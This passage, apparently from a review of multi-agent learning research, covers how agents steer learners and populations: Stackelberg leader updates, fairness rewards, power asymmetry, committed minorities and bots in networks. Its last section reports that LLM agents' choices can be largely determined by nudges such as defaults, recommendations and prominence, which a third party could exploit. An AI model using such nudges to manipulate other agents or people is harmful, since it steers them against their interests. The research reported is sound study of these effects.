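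An agent can also steer the group by writing a good proposal. Tewolde and colleagues found that one well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate, especially with contracts. The other models respond to the proposal but do not learn from one game to the next.

In a further test, models that earned more became more common over 1,000 simulated steps. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average payoff rose to at least 0.99. But this procedure doesn't change how any model plays. The average rises because weaker models become rare, so the result doesn't show that they learn to cooperate or benefit from the others' cooperation.

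### Giving the weaker agent the leader's role

Steering an agent that is still learning is a different task from out-negotiating a fixed model. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested steering in *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula*, using two learning agents that each move a cart to balance a pole on it. A spring joins the carts, so each agent can push or pull the other's cart. When one pole falls, each step costs its agent 1 point and earns the other agent 1 point until the second pole also falls.

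The researchers made agent 1 the *leader* by changing its update to

∇J = ∇₁J − ∇₁₂J · (∇₂²J)⁻¹ · ∇₂J

where J is agent 1's return and −J is agent 2's. The second term estimates how agent 2's best response will shift when agent 1 changes its policy, and what that shift is worth to agent 1. In the two-variable example used for LOLA, an update of this kind takes x to 2, the best commitment, while LOLA with a look-ahead step of 0.5 stops at 1.

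The disadvantaged agent could exert only 30% as much force as its opponent. When both agents used ordinary updates, it did much worse than the stronger agent. When it was the leader, it did about as well as its opponent, with a mean score of 4.57 over 320 games. Individual scores ranged from −852 to 751, and the agents came from only four training runs. When the agents had equal force and both used ordinary updates, agent 1 still averaged 49.8, so small differences from zero mean little.

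Agent 1 was weaker only in force. It needed access to agent 2's parameters, and each of its updates took about 7.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one. The experiment therefore shows that information and computation can compensate for a lack of force. Neither this experiment nor ShapeLLM, in which both agents start as copies of the same model, varies how capable the shaper is. The game in the first experiment is also zero-sum, so agent 1 gained only what agent 2 lost.

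In theory, an agent can also become the leader if the other agent learns faster. Yang and colleagues tried this with a simulated hopping robot and an adversary that pushes its foot. The adversary made ten updates for each update of the robot, so it approximated a best response to the robot's slowly changing policy. The robot's average reward rose only from 474 to 522 over 20 training runs, perhaps because the robot was still a naive learner.

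In a simulated fencing game, attackers trained as leaders sometimes learned more sophisticated tactics. The researchers trained 70 attackers under different settings and tested them against a hand-written defender that none had met in training. Most attackers were cautious whatever the setting. The two best had trained as leaders, and they learned to lure the defender into an awkward arm position before attacking.

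### Unequal rewards and abilities

In the cart and fencing games, one agent's gain is the other's loss. *Fairness over Equality* examines inequality in social dilemmas, where agents can also gain together. In its version of Harvest, five agents earn 0.5 points per apple and five earn 1.5, and all ten learn by Q-learning with neural networks. The beam in this version removes its target from the game for 25 steps. With no added reward, the agents overharvested, and the low-reward agents used the beam more aggressively.

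Inequity aversion, which rewards fairness, helped in some ways but had odd effects on the low-reward agents. If every agent collects ten apples, the low-reward agents get 5 points each and the others get 15, so inequity aversion penalises the low-reward agents even though all the agents behaved identically. The low-reward agents eventually stopped moving, which left the remaining apples to the others.

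Another method, social value orientation, penalises an agent when the ratio of the others' rewards to its own departs from a target, such as an equal split. With this penalty, low-reward agents aimed the beam at high-reward agents in particular, which narrowed the gap in rewards by keeping the high-reward agents away from the apples. The low-reward agents strongly influenced the high-reward ones, but this influence did not encourage cooperation.

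To correct this, the researchers compare each agent's recent reward, e, with the lowest and highest values it has had so far in the episode:

ê = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

The fairness rewards then use ê instead of e. The researchers also gave agents with more effect on others a larger fairness weight, and let agents estimate how others are doing from what they see and what visible neighbours report. With these changes, low-reward agents resumed harvesting and no longer singled out the richer ones. In a two-agent Coin Game with unequal rewards, the revised inequity aversion led both agents to collect only their own coins.

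Similar problems arose when agents differed in ability instead of reward. In another version of Harvest, half the agents had a beam with a wider reach. Inequity aversion raised returns but widened the gap between the two groups, and the revised method removed that gap.

The correction measures an agent's success against its own highest recent reward, which can hide exclusion. If others keep an agent away from the apples from the start, that highest reward will be low, so the agent may appear to do as well as everyone else while earning almost nothing.

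### Unequal power to benefit a partner

Agents with unequal earnings can still cooperate, but cooperation may fail when one agent can offer more than the other. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) models two agents that each incur a cost c when they cooperate. The more powerful agent's cooperation gives its partner a benefit of (1 + α)b, and the less powerful agent's cooperation gives (1 − α)b, where α measures the inequality of power. The total benefit of mutual cooperation is always 2b.

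Each agent either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. The pair meets again with probability w after each round, which has the same effect as a discount factor. Mutual tit-for-tat is stable only if

w > c / ((1 − α)b)

The powerful agent sets this limit because it receives the smaller benefit. With b = 1 and c = 0.4, the two agents need these probabilities of meeting again:

| Inequality of power, α | Less powerful agent | More powerful agent |
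| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | None is high enough |

As inequality grows, the less powerful agent has more reason to cooperate and the more powerful one has less. At α = 0.6, the stronger agent gains 0.4 from the weaker agent's cooperation and gives up 0.4 to keep it. The weaker agent's threat to stop cooperating therefore has no effect, although the two could still gain 1.2 between them by cooperating. The table is consistent with the earlier calculation that an agent can steer another by tit-for-tat only if it can withhold something valuable enough.

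In the Snowdrift game, when agents were fairly unlikely to meet again, the most successful strategy was to reciprocate with equally or more powerful partners but defect against less powerful ones. This left the weaker agent to clear the road while the stronger one benefited without contributing.

These results come from equations and simulations in which successful strategies spread through a population, but individuals do not learn. Colnaghi and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which people with less to gain from cooperation were more tempted to defect, as the model predicts.

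### Small groups and large populations

A minority can shift the majority by refusing to adapt. *Naming games* model this process. Two agents meet, each says a word, and they succeed if the words match. Ordinary agents use their memory of earlier meetings to guess what the next partner will say, while members of a *committed minority* always use the same word.

Suppose everyone uses word A except a committed fraction f, which uses B. An ordinary agent says whichever word it heard more often in its last three meetings. If a fraction q of all agents currently says A, an ordinary agent has heard A at least twice with probability 3q² − 2q³. The next value of q is therefore

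q′ = (1 − f)(3q² − 2q³)

If f is 10%, q falls from 90% to 83% and stays there, so most agents keep using A. If f is 12%, q keeps falling until everyone uses B. The tipping point is f = 1/9, or about 11%. If agents go by their last five meetings instead, the tipping point rises to about 17%, because a longer memory makes it less likely that an agent hears mostly B by chance.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) uses naming games to study how language models form conventions. It reports that theoretical models put the critical mass between 10% and 40% of the population. Observations of human societies vary more. Some studies propose 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership, while others describe minorities as small as 0.3% setting off large linguistic or social changes. A naming game is a favourable case for a minority, since ordinary agents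 have no preference between words as long as they match.

In a social dilemma, the minority has to overcome the temptation to defect. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, place bots at random in a network where each agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with k neighbours. Ordinary agents tend to copy neighbours that earn more. The bots follow a fixed rule and reward cooperation, as tit-for-tat does. If cooperating costs c and benefits a neighbour by b, the share of bots needed for cooperation to prevail over defection in the long run is

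p* = ( (c/b)k − 1 ) / (k − 1)

or zero if this is negative. With four neighbours and c/b = 2/7, the value in their main simulations, bots have to make up about 5% of the network. With c/b = 1/2, they have to make up a third.

A small minority of bots can shift a network toward cooperation, but cooperation was highest when bots made up 40–50% of the network. Beyond that, bots separate cooperators and leave ordinary agents with few neighbours to copy. With the main simulations' settings, Fu and colleagues' formula gives long-run cooperation of 42% without bots and about 78% when 45% of agents are bots.

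The bots raise cooperation partly by rewarding it and partly by reducing contact between defectors and cooperators. Even bots that never give their neighbours anything raise cooperation to about 56% at the same share, so the gain from 56% to 78% is a better measure of how much the bots' behaviour matters. Fu and colleagues also simulated bots controlled by language models, some at well-connected points in the network, and again found a minimum share and a best share. The ordinary agents were also simulated, and people may change their behaviour for reasons other than a neighbour's higher earnings.

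### Steering by controlling the options

An agent can also steer another by controlling which options and information it sees. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes a policy that steers people this way. Participants chose between two sets of exercises for a patient, and the policy decided what kind of AI assistance, if any, to show them. The researchers trained versions of the policy for different aims, including making people's decisions more accurate and helping them learn the task.

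New participants were then randomly assigned either to a baseline policy or to one suited to their need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking). The policy that aims at learning resembles a shaper, because it chooses its actions for what the person will learn from them. However, it had learned from data on earlier participants. The person also benefits from a better decision, so the experiment provides little evidence about steering people against their own interests.

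Language models can be steered in the same way. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* examines how models choose when someone changes the default option, recommends an option, makes one more prominent or reveals information in advance. Even mild changes could largely determine a model's choices. Some models decided without looking at any information, while others paid heavily to reveal too much of it. Adding examples to the prompt sometimes made this information-gathering less extreme but did little to reduce the effect of nudges.

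The models in these tests respond to a nudge without learning from its consequences. Another party can exploit this just by controlling how the choice is presented, which a simple program or a website's designer may be able to do. It doesn't need to match the model's reasoning ability or predict how the model learns.
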